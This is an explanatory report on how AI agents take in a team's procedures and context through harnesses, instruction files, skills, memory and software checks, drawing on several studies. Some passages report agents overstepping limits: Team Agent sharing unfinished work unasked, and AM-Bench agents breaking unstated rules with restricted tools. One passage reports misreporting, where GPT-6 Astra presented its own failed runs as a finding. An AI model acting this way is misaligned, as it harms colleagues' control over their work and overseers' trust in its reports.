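# How software agents acquire and update a team's procedures and context

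## What teams know and where a software agent can store it

A software agent is a program that pursues a task over several steps and takes actions such as looking up an order, editing a file, writing to a customer or issuing a payment. In most current agents, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses each step. Companies now place these agents in teams of people, where they answer support requests, write software and prepare reports alongside the employees who used to do all of this work.

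A team depends on knowledge that no general-purpose model has. Its members know how they handle a recurring task, what they are trying to achieve this quarter, who may decide what, and which documents on the shared drive still apply. A new employee absorbs much of this in the first few weeks, mostly without being taught. A software agent has only what a person or program gives it, and the team's knowledge keeps changing afterwards. Adding this knowledge and revising it later are both hard, first because of how language models store information.

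### Why a finished session leaves nothing behind

A language model continues the text it is given, and the continuation depends on the model's weights and context window. Training sets the weights, which are numbers inside the model, and ordinary use does not change them. The context window is the limited text the model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. The larger window can hold several novels, but a company's email and documents far exceed it.

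The software around the model is its harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model ("Agent = Model + Harness"). *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as the software that controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its state and when a run may stop. The term is new, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, offers its own account only as a synthesis of current practice. The most useful definition for a team's knowledge comes from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), which treats the harness as a system for managing context, meant to give the model everything useful for the task at every step and nothing irrelevant or misleading.

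At the start of a session, the harness combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a text and sends it to the model. The model might reply with a request to look up an order. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text to the model again, and so on until the task is done. The model appears to remember the conversation because each new request includes the earlier text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the model alone a "stateless text-completion engine". OpenAI likewise tells developers that each request to its models is "independent and stateless". Its newer interface can carry a conversation forward for the developer, but OpenAI does this by storing the earlier turns and supplying them to the model again, and it bills for them again as input.

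A conversation does not change the model. If an employee mentions on Monday that a rule has changed and no program saves the sentence, Tuesday's session starts without it. According to Anthropic, two mechanisms carry knowledge between Claude Code sessions: instruction files that people write and notes that the model writes. Both are stored on disk, outside the model. An instruction can also be lost during a session. When a conversation grows too long, the harness shortens it, and a rule that existed only in the chat may be lost. The project's main instruction file is kept because the harness rereads it from disk. Conversations also don't become training data by default. OpenAI does not train its models on what customers send through its programming interface unless they explicitly consent.

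### Procedures, goals and context

In an invented example, a support team at an online shop lets its software agent approve refunds up to $200 and has it send larger ones to Ana for a decision. A page in the team's handbook describes this procedure. Months later, the team raises the limit to $500, and Ana moves to another job in the company. The old page stays in the archive, where a search still finds it.

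A procedure, such as the refund rule, is a team's agreed way of doing a recurring task, including the conditions, the exceptions and who must approve. A goal is the result the team wants, and it can change while the procedure stays the same. After a month of late deliveries, the shop's main goal may be to keep its customers, but a wave of fraud may change that goal to stopping its losses. Team context is what members know about their team's work, such as roles, priorities, conventions, history and which documents are in force.

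Suppose a customer asks for a $350 refund. Someone handling the request needs to know which limit applies today to follow the procedure. They need to know the goal to decide what the rule doesn't specify, such as whether to offer a voucher first. They also need context to understand that "send it to Ana" always meant "send it to whoever is in charge of refunds".

A human colleague would pick up most of this without being told. She was at Ana's farewell lunch, or noticed that Ana's name had gone from the rota. She heard the person at the next desk approve $350 and asked about it. She knows that nobody works from the archive, and if she opened the old page, she would see Ana's name and realise the page was old. She may not know who now decides above $500, but she knows that somebody must, and whom to ask. An agent with only the old page in its context window has none of these clues. It sends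 the $350 request to Ana, who no longer handles refunds, and the customer waits. The page accurately records what the team once decided, but it now holds a stale rule, meaning one that was once in force and has been replaced but can still be found.

Real teams also have this problem. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a group at Microsoft Research that kept goals, specifications and meeting transcripts in one repository for people and agents. The agents consulted the goals and specifications first, but the group often changed its thinking in meetings without updating those files, so the newer thinking was somewhere in 186 transcripts. This is a small group's account of its own work, so it cannot show how common the problem is. It does show that the problem can arise even among people who set out to avoid it.

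### Tacit knowledge, common ground and shared mental models

Ana could have stated the new limit in five seconds. Other things a support worker knows are much harder to put into words. These are usually called tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not written down and may be unable to state in full. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to say how. His later book *The Tacit Dimension* has the better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell".

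Teachers can pass on skills in words, but Polanyi argued that this works only because pupils work out for themselves what the words leave out. He gave the example of medical students, for whom a textbook's list of symptoms is useless until they have learnt to apply it at the bedside. An experienced support worker's judgement that a complaint is dishonest may be tacit in this strict sense. Asking her to write down everything she knows will capture the $500 limit, but probably only part of that judgement.

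Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that people working together share and know that they share. Clark and Brennan (1991) argued in *Grounding in Communication* that all collective action rests on common ground and that people have to update it moment by moment. They called this updating "grounding", in which speaker and listener continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats the last words as a question, he confirms them, and she says no. It takes all of these steps for both of them to believe that she has understood his question. Someone who writes "send larger refunds to Ana" in a handbook gets no such confirmation and doesn't find out what a later reader takes it to mean.

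A shared mental model is the compatible understanding that team members have of their task and of one another. Cannon-Bowers and Salas introduced the idea to team research in 1990, after watching expert teams coordinate while barely speaking. In a 1993 chapter with Converse, they described the model as covering the task's goals, procedures and equipment, and the team's roles, norms and expertise. Members can know different things as long as they know who knows what.

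The idea has good support. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 65 studies in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010) and found that teams with better-organised knowledge of this kind worked together better and performed better. These are correlations, and the influence probably runs both ways, since working together also builds this knowledge.

Later researchers asked what a machine would need to count as a team member, and predictability was one requirement. When Lindley and colleagues write that an agent "understands" its team, they mean only the records it keeps and the actions it produces. They also found that people overestimate how much understanding they share. In their study, a scientific team had its agent ask the group questions one at a time, and three members gave three different answers to one of them. Before then, the team had no common view on that question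 that anyone could have copied into an agent.

### Four places to keep a team's knowledge

Whatever a team manages to state can be kept in the model's weights, in instructions the harness loads at the start of a session, in a store the agent searches when it needs something, or in ordinary software that checks an action and can block it.

| Place | Who can change it | When a change takes effect | Can a person read it? |
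|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company that trains the model, or a team with the means to retrain it | After a new round of training | No |
| Instructions loaded at the start | Anyone with permission to edit the file | At the next session | Yes |
| Store searched when needed | Anyone who writes to it, often including the agent | At the next search that finds the new entry | Yes, though hardly anyone reads all of it |
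| Software that checks or blocks actions | Programmers and administrators | As soon as they put the new version into service | Yes, if the person reads code |

The model's weights hold general knowledge, such as what a refund is and how to word a polite refusal, but not this shop's refund limit. If the limit were in the weights, the team couldn't find the number and correct it directly. They would have to retrain the model, which could make it worse at other tasks.

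Loaded instructions are the easiest to inspect. Coding agents read them from context files with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's context window already contains the instruction files, saved notes, tool names and short descriptions of skills before the user types anything. Skills are stored packages of instructions that the agent opens when a task calls for them. All of these share the window's limited space. Anthropic describes the instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". It advises keeping each file under 200 lines because the model follows longer ones less reliably, and warns that if two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

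A searchable store has far more room. It may be the company's wiki, its archive of support tickets, or agent memory, meaning records that the harness keeps outside the model, in plain text files or a database, and brings back in later sessions. Claude Code combines loading with searching. The harness loads the beginning of an index of notes at the start of every session, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and the model opens the detailed notes only when it needs them. A fact in a store helps only if the agent looks for it and finds it. The scientific team that Lindley and colleagues followed kept slides, definitions and earlier work in a shared repository, but the repository did not flag what had changed, and the agents did not reliably bring up earlier material when it could have mattered.

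Ordinary software can enforce a rule regardless of how the model reads it. In Claude Code, it can take the form of hooks, which Anthropic describes as commands that run at set points whatever the model chooses to do. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) compared written guidance with software checks on a refund policy that required an agent to open a ticket, offer an extension and offer a service credit before refunding anyone. With written guidance alone, refunds went out too early in 9 of 30 trials in a flat arrangement, 18 of 30 with several agents, and 5 of 30 under SKILDER, a system that reveals tools to an agent according to its role. With software checking the order of steps, no refund went out early in 30 trials of the flat arrangement or 30 of SKILDER. The software blocked early refund attempts in 8 of the flat trials and 12 of the SKILDER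 trials, and the agents went on to complete the steps and make a valid refund in only 6 and 8 of those, respectively.

A check can also give the wrong result if somebody codes the rule incorrectly. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that tests an agent's requests against fixed policies before any tool runs because, AWS says, agents may misinterpret business rules. The example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is close to the invented team's rule: only a user named John may process refunds, and only of "$500 or less". But the code beneath it allows only amounts *below* 500, so the software would always block John from refunding exactly $500, though a person who reads code could spot the mistake.

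For the invented support team, raising the limit therefore means changing the loaded instructions, the archived page and any software check. If the team edits only the instructions, the agent will try to approve the $350 refund and a check still set at $200 will block it. If the team changes only the check, the agent will keep sending $350 requests to Ana without triggering the check.

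## Why software agents misread the teams they join

A team can correct a stated rule, such as a refund limit, when it notices a mistake. But teams also follow unstated rules, such as when to show unfinished work to colleagues or whom to leave out of a discussion. An agent with access to all of a team's files can still break these rules. Researchers who studied how people work with machines offered an explanation in the early 2000s.

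### What team members owe one another

People who work together have an agreement to do so, though they rarely state it. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004) calls this the Basic Compact. They agree to make coordination easier and to keep it from breaking down. They align their goals at least partly, and each shares responsibility for building and repairing common ground. In the invented support team, a worker who hears a colleague quote the old $200 limit has a duty to the others to speak up, even if no job description mentions it.

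The same year, Klein and colleagues listed ten challenges for designers who want to make automation a "team player". The first is to have the machine enter into a Basic Compact. Several others concern common ground. The machine needs an adequate model of what the people around it are doing, and it has to make its own status and intentions visible and interpret people's signals about theirs. It should also be predictable, accept direction, and negotiate about goals when the situation changes.

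Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, their method for designing robots that work alongside people, sorted eight of the ten challenges under three requirements:

- **Observability:** each party makes the relevant parts of its status and knowledge visible to the others, and can interpret what they show in return.
- **Predictability:** each party acts regularly enough for the others to rely on it when they plan their own actions.
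- **Directability:** each party can direct the others and take direction from them, whether through a command or through something as light as a warning.

They advise designers to aim for enough of each rather than the maximum, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

By these standards, the invented refund agent that works from an outdated page does fairly well on two counts. It acts consistently, sending every request above $200 to Ana, and anyone who may edit its instructions can redirect it. But it fails on observability. The agent can't see the rota, which no longer lists Ana, and the team may not notice that the agent is using the old page until a customer complains.

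A more independent machine would not necessarily do better. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) objected to ranking machines by how much they can do alone. The usual scale runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Even a machine that can carry out a whole task relies on people to tell it their preferences and the limits on what it may do, and people rely on it to report what it has done. Some of these dependencies are "hard", because the work can't go on without them. Others are "soft", as when a colleague mentions that she is running late or that it has started to rain, and the work goes a little better. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones in how well they handle the soft kind, though they base this on their own observations and did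 not measure it.

News of a higher refund limit may spread through a team this way. Nobody has to tell the agent, and work continues if nobody does.

### Team Agent at Google

Most experiments on people and AI "teammates" have put strangers together for a short task in a laboratory. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied existing teams at work. Google developers had built an agent, which the study calls Team Agent, and added it to more than 20 of the company's teams. Over five months, the people and the agent produced about 41,000 conversational turns. Team Agent had its own account, and a team could give it the same access as a human colleague. It took part in group chats, shared documents and the bug-tracking system, and it kept a separate memory for each team. It also acted without being asked. For example, it could schedule a meeting if a chat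 seemed to call for one.

In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people across 11 of the teams. Eleven of the interviewees were software engineers, and the rest were research scientists and managers. Some had used the agent for a week and others for five months. Team Agent could read much of what its colleagues read, so it had far more information than the refund agent with its single page. It still made mistakes that an experienced colleague would have avoided, and each mistake roughly indicates which unwritten rule it lacked.

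Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current and authoritative, and it repeatedly brought old or speculative notes into live discussions as though they settled the matter. One participant said it talked about such notes "like it's the law of the land". For the team, a document counts only while people work by it. Members know that a planning note from the spring records what somebody was thinking at the time. The Microsoft groups that Lindley and colleagues followed had similar trouble with outdated files, so this failure, at least, is not unique to Google.

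Team Agent also compared successive versions of a document and reported the differences as contradictions. Developers in one team arrived in the morning to find a batch of comments saying that one passage was wrong and another didn't match. Many of them spent part of the morning looking into the comments instead of doing their normal work, but the reported errors were not real. People who write together assume that a new version replaces the old one. They also assume that a brainstorm is only talk, but Team Agent turned informal discussions into new documents, which one participant said nobody had ever opened.

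In another team, the agent tagged a vice-president in 16 bugs. An organisation chart would show that this person ranked above the team, but not that engineers sort out bugs among themselves and, presumably, involve an executive only in decisions they can't make. Qadri and colleagues describe the error as mistaking a person's presence in the organisation for a part in the daily work.

Team Agent shared a participant's unfinished poster without permission. The participant had left the poster in the team's folder. When someone in the chat asked how it was going, the participant said that it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted the link. This probably broke no access rule, since the folder was the team's, but it did break the rule that the author of unfinished work decides when others see it.

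Writing such discretion into software is difficult. The developers wrote one strict rule that stopped Team Agent from using what people told it privately when it worked in the group chat. Some participants found that this made the agent less useful. One pointed out that a good programme manager listens to private remarks and acts on them in the group without repeating them. Where one agent shared its memory between several chat spaces, people worried instead that it would repeat too much. Another participant added that engineers also sometimes misjudge what they may share.

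Team Agent also mistook debate for conflict. When people in one chat were adding points of view, it noted that two of them seemed to want to talk about different things and offered them a meeting. One participant said they were doing fine in the chat. Another pointed out that somebody now had to turn down a meeting with a colleague, even though neither of them had wanted it. People in a team like this think a question through by arguing in the chat, and they don't need a mediator to do it.

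But people elsewhere welcomed almost the same behaviour. One participant was glad when the agent suggested a meeting to end a long back-and-forth. Another praised it for moving two people who were monopolising a 1,500-person channel into a side thread. "Suggest a meeting when a discussion gets long" would therefore be a poor rule to write down. Colleagues consider the size of the channel, who is talking and whether the discussion is still making progress, and they would probably struggle to explain how they weigh these things.

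The agent's own signals also caused trouble. In these teams, an emoji or a quick reply can tell everyone that somebody is dealing with a problem. One participant who posted requests for help found that colleagues stopped answering once Team Agent had reacted, because they assumed someone was handling the problem, but the agent was not helping. Klein and colleagues had asked for machines that both read people's signals and send clear ones, whereas Team Agent unintentionally sent a false one.

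### Nine people and one agent

Ordinary office software takes instructions from one user at a time, but one participant compared Team Agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Qadri and colleagues found no settled view of who controlled the agent or who could correct it. If one member wanted more reminders and another wanted none, an intern would soon learn whose decision was final, or would ask. An agent has only the messages it is given and whatever its harness has saved, and these may not show who outranks whom.

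Even a clear order could have an uncertain result. When an engineering lead told Team Agent in a team-wide channel to stop talking, it sent the lead a private message asking for such feedback in private. The lead was impressed and shared the message with the group. Another participant told the agent to respond less often. It agreed, but the participant didn't know where in its memory it had recorded the change. In Coactive Design's terms, the team couldn't observe what the instruction had changed, so it couldn't tell whether it had directed the agent.

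Many participants nevertheless found the agent useful, and one called it a "lifesaver". They relied on it to follow changing information about projects, take over administrative tasks and connect related work. One engineer's design document had been lost in a chat for a month when a technical lead asked Team Agent for a good design document. The agent returned that one, and the lead approved it. The same engineer was also pleased when the agent pointed out that their work had drifted from the team's plan. In another team, the agent found a bug in a way that one participant said no human would have tried. Much of this value comes from the agent reading more than any one person has time to read, and people could usually judge the results quickly.

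Some teams dealt with the failures by treating Team Agent as a new employee. They gave it small tasks in the team's own chat, where a mistake did little harm, and planned to give it more freedom as it proved itself. Qadri and colleagues recommend this approach to designers, but their own interviews suggest that an agent's success at one task is little evidence of how it will handle another. A person who is excellent at one part of a job is seldom hopeless at another, whereas this agent was very good at debugging and still got the social norms wrong.

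Some people also protected themselves by moving sensitive subjects, such as hiring, to chats without the agent, and one participant suspected that the team was using its main chat less. An agent that drives people out of the shared chat has less material from which to learn how the team works.

These findings rest on what 17 people at one company remembered and chose to tell. The researchers deliberately picked both enthusiasts and critics, so the interviews show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. The researchers did not check the accounts against logs of what the agent had done. Google's staff are also unusually willing to try new technology. Some of the co-authors built Team Agent, although they had no part in the interviews or their analysis and saw only anonymised quotations. The agent's developers deliberately gave it a great deal of initiative, and an agent with less would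 have tagged fewer vice-presidents even if it knew no more about the team.

### Agents seldom ask

A new employee who doesn't know a rule can ask about it. Grounding, as Clark and Brennan described it, depends on such questions, and early chat models were poor at asking them. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next message in human conversations from teaching, emotional support and persuasion, then counted requests for clarification, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain any of these. Human teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, and the model in 0.6%. Shaikh and colleagues concluded that preference training, which steers a model towards the answers raters like best, makes this worse. Raters presumably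 find a direct answer more helpful than a question.

Logs of real conversations give a similar picture. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that people asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their turns and models in 2%, hence its headline that models clarify three times less often. But this compares users with assistants, and a person playing the assistant in the third set of conversations also clarified in only 2% of turns. The difference is clearer in how often users had to repair a misunderstanding, which they did in 18% of their turns with a model and 3% with a human assistant. Even this comparison is rough, because the tasks differed somewhat between the sets.

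These studies concern chat, where the user can usually correct a wrong guess with another message. An agent may act on its guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on three models that worked on incomplete tasks in a simulated company and could use a tool to ask the user questions. Each model had 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, respectively. By then, an agent in a real team might already have sent a message or changed a file based on its guess.

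The largest and most recent of these tests, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses. It used 48 tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory or reporting on access logs. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the information needed to do the work (for example, which source is authoritative), or the rules on what the agent may do were vague or missing. Running every combination three times gave 20,160 runs.

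On the incomplete versions, agents asked a question in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% of runs in the fourth. The harness made more difference than the model, so a team might get more questions from the same model by changing the software around it. Not asking is no fault if the agent can find the answer for itself, but the results suggest that it usually couldn't:

| What the task description lacked | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
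|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Information needed for the work | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Most runs in which the agents weren't given a goal ended with the task unfinished, which somebody is likely to notice. When the agents were given a goal but not the rules, they finished as often as ever, but none of the finished runs followed the rules. That result is partly due to the test's design, because nobody can reliably follow a rule they have never heard, and Huang and colleagues had supplied restricted tools that an agent could misuse. The more important finding for a team is that the agents mostly went ahead without asking.

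In this test, nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same system's average on the complete task. Success on tasks with a missing goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. On tasks with missing rules, it rose only from zero to 3.2%, because agents rarely asked when the rules were unclear. This may be because an agent can keep working without knowing that something is prohibited, while a missing goal gets in its way. Several of Team Agent's worst mistakes fit this explanation, since nothing about posting a link or tagging a vice-president would have held the agent up and prompted a question.

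Telling a model to ask more often is not enough. In experiments by Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, models given such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing information. An agent that asked about everything would burden a team. Li and colleagues therefore train the model with two rewards, one for questions whose answers make the correct result more likely and one that depends on whether the request was ambiguous. Both rewards require training examples with known right answers, which a team's unwritten rules don't provide.

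### Missing context or limited ability

*AM-Bench* partly tests whether agents misread teams because they lack information or because their models aren't capable enough. The same models, in the same harnesses, attempted the same tasks with and without the information they needed. They succeeded in 76.5% of runs on the complete versions and in far fewer on all the others, so information mattered most on these tasks. But nearly a quarter of runs failed even with complete information, some because they ran out of time.

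The information missing from that test would fit into a few sentences, but not everything a team knows can be stated so briefly. The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own regular work, including graphic design and research planning, and graded them by the standards it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. In one task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

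Here the model had the context but used it poorly. The cause may be a lack of ability or of tacit knowledge, since finished charts show what the designers decided but not why. Polanyi's medical students had the same difficulty with their textbook. Another of Epoch's cases points more clearly to ability. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Avoiding that mistake takes a sound sense of how experiments go wrong, not inside knowledge of Epoch.

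Models are also becoming more capable. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. This progress has not yet extended to the rest of the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including two newer ones, met Epoch's standard for employees. That result alone can't show whether more background knowledge would have helped them.

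Team Agent's failures seem to have had both causes. The participant with the poster wrote in the chat that they couldn't wait to show it to everyone, which implies that they hadn't shown it yet. A more capable model might have drawn that conclusion from the same words, and might also have seen that two documents were successive versions of one text. But if a team drops a plan over lunch and nobody records the decision, even a more capable model would have to ask or wait until somebody told it.

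## Instruction files and skills written by the team

Teams write their rules in files that the harness loads every session, so they don't have to keep explaining them to the agent. Programmers adopted these files early, and most of the research concerns coding agents. Automated tests can check much of a programmer's work, which lets researchers measure the files' effects.

### How a context file reaches the model

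A context file is plain text in a project's main folder, next to the code. Suppose the online shop's programmers keep this AGENTS.md with the software that pays out refunds:

```
# Refund service
Pays out refunds for the online shop. The payment code is in payments/.
- After every change, run "make test-refunds". The full test suite takes 25 minutes.
- Store amounts of money as whole cents.
- Never edit anything in payments/archive/. The auditors need it unchanged.
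- Ask the refunds lead before changing the approval limit.
```

The heading and the text below it give an overview, which the agent could also work out by looking through the folder. The line about tests gives a command the agent would otherwise have to guess and a reason not to run the slow full suite. The line about cents records a convention, because code that stored amounts differently might work on its own but conflict with the surrounding code. The line about the archive prohibits an action and explains why. The last line requires approval for one kind of change. It names a role instead of Ana, so it stays correct when somebody else takes over, but the agent still has to find out who holds the role.

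*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes how the harness looks for the instruction file when a session starts, adds its text to the prompt and keeps it there while the agent works. The model doesn't have to open the file itself.

Larger projects often have several such files, for example one for the whole project and another for a subfolder with its own conventions. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven agents, most of them coding agents, as it stood in July 2026. Eight of the eleven find context files automatically, but they combine them differently:

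| Agent | What its harness does with several context files |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Loads files set by administrators, by the user and by the project |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Joins all files from the project's main folder down to the current folder, with the current folder's file last |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Merges the user's, extensions' and project's files if the user trusts the folder, and adds a subfolder's file when work reaches it |
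| Mistral Vibe (Mistral) | Loads the user's and project's files, and adds a subfolder's file when the agent reads something in that subfolder |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | Uses only the first kind of file it finds, and blocks any file that contains text resembling an attack on the model |

These differences affect what a rule does. When a rule in a subfolder contradicts one in the main folder, Codex CLI gives the model both, and only their order suggests which should take precedence. When a project has both a HERMES.md and an AGENTS.md, Hermes loads only the HERMES.md. The same files may therefore amount to different instructions when a team switches agents.

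An agent may not read an instruction file unless the file has the name it expects. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, had to add an import line to CLAUDE.md because Claude Code did not then read AGENTS.md by default. Of the 2,388 projects that Zarzycki (2026) found with both files, in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, 1,540 worked around this problem by using CLAUDE.md mainly to point to AGENTS.md. Zarzycki reports that Claude Code has supported AGENTS.md since 18 September 2026.

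### How an agent finds and opens a skill

A context file takes up space in the context window during every task, including those it has nothing to do with. That is wasteful for a long procedure that the team needs once a week. A skill avoids this by keeping the procedure in a separate folder, in a file called SKILL.md, with a name and a short description at the top. The invented support team might write this one:

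```
---
name: late-delivery-refund
description: Use when a customer wants money back because an order came late.
---
1. Look up the order and compare the promised date with the delivery date.
2. If the order was late, offer a voucher for the same amount.
3. If the customer declines the voucher, refund up to $500.
   Send larger amounts to the refunds lead.
```

At the start of a session, the harness puts only the skill's name and description into the context window. When a customer writes that a parcel came a week late, the model matches the message to the description and calls the skill, and the harness adds the skill's three steps to the context window. If the steps mentioned a script or a price list in the same folder, the model could open that too.

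Nine of the eleven agents in Barbaste and colleagues' study support skills, and eight of those nine load them in this way. The exception, OpenClaw, loads whole skills at the start but leaves out any that need a program the computer lacks. Claude Code can hold a skill back until the agent touches certain files. Codex CLI users can also call a skill by typing its name after a dollar sign. The file format is nearly the same across agents, and six of them look in the same shared folder, so a team can often write a skill once and use it with several agents. Hermes and Gemini CLI can also draft skills from finished work.

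Whether the model opens a skill depends heavily on the skill's description. If the team had written "Procedure RF-7", the model would have little reason to open the file for a late parcel, and the three steps would have no effect. An agent may not open a document even when it is available. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou of open-source projects with rules on AI contributions. Without a reminder, agents opened the file with those rules in only 12 of 347 runs. Agents should open skills more often than that, because the model at least sees their descriptions. But a rule that applies to every task belongs in the context file, or in a software check if breaking it would cause serious problems.

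### What teams write and how often they revise it

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories, the folders in which software projects keep their code and its history. The files were for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, and the typical file had a few hundred words. The researchers sorted the contents of 332 of them by hand:

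| Topic | Share of files that cover it |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Details of writing code, such as style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process | 65.1% |
| Building and running the software | 63.0% |
| The agent's role and behaviour | 24.1% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| Planning and management of the project | 5.4% |

Most of this is about code. A team's current goals would probably fall under planning and management, the rarest topic in the study, so an agent that reads a typical file learns how to run the tests but not what the team is trying to achieve.

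Teams changed between 59% and 67% of instruction files, depending on the agent, in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). The median gap between commits was about a day for Claude Code and Codex files and three days for Copilot files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues take these gaps to mean that developers add instructions as new needs come up, since someone adjusting a prompt that didn't work would make many changes within an hour.

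The revisions mostly add text. In a sample of 100 later commits, 66 added instructions and 32 reworded existing ones, while the researchers recorded only 19 deletions. Files collect stale rules because developers rarely delete old instructions, which *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) notes is also why context files keep growing.

By October 2026, the practice was common but far from universal. Zarzycki checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The typical set of instructions had 818 words, and about half included a rule on checking work before declaring it finished. About a third showed some trace of a generator, a tool, text shared with other projects or an AI-assisted first draft, so not every line in them records a team decision.

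### Whether agents follow the files

A written rule helps only if the agent follows it, and researchers have measured this in two ways. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied what agents had done in real projects. They extracted 14,902 instructions from 621 versions of context files. Fewer than half were explicit, concrete and checkable from the saved files. An instruction to run a style checker, for example, usually can't be checked this way, because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it. For the instructions that qualified, a model wrote small programs to look for evidence that agents had followed them, and in the end the researchers could compare 2,053 instructions with agents' commits.

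On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. They followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3%, with few in between. Part of this split arises because a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit and so could score only 0% or 100%. But when Voria and colleagues kept only the instructions that applied to at least five commits, agents still followed 86.2% of them either always or never.

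The percentages are rough, because only 67 of the 94 checking programs that one of the researchers inspected tested the instruction correctly. Some of the rest were too strict because they treated an example in the file as a requirement, while others counted an irrelevant commit as compliant. A team can't use these figures to estimate its own agent's reliability, but it has good reason to check which of its instructions the agent never follows.

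McMillan ran a controlled experiment with a simple instruction to begin every new or changed function (a small unit of code) with a particular comment. Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, McMillan varied the instruction file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the instruction within it, split the text over several files and added a second file that contradicted the instruction. None of these changes had a detectable effect. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice to keep files under 200 lines, but a single easy instruction is a weak test of that advice, because an agent may follow one instruction and still fail to follow forty.

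Compliance varied more within a session. With each additional function the agent wrote, the odds that it would add the comment fell by about 5.6%. McMillan had not planned to test for this decline, and it was uneven, but it suggests that an agent can become less likely to follow a rule even while the rule's text is still in the context window.

Software checks also improve compliance with instruction files. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the same rules in the prompt alone.

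Agents sometimes follow a file too readily. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also reports that Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match a rules file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20. A person who noticed the conflict between the rules and the working code would probably have asked which was right.

### Whether the files help agents finish their tasks

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave agents real programming tasks with and without context files. They built 138 of the tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written context files. The other 300 came from SWE-bench, a standard test made from past problems in popular Python projects, none of which had context files.

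The researchers tested four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each attempted the tasks under up to three conditions:

- **No file:** the researchers removed any context file.
- **Generated file:** a model wrote the file, using the command that the agent's maker recommends for this.
- **Developers' file:** the agent had the project's own file. Only the 138 new tasks allowed this.

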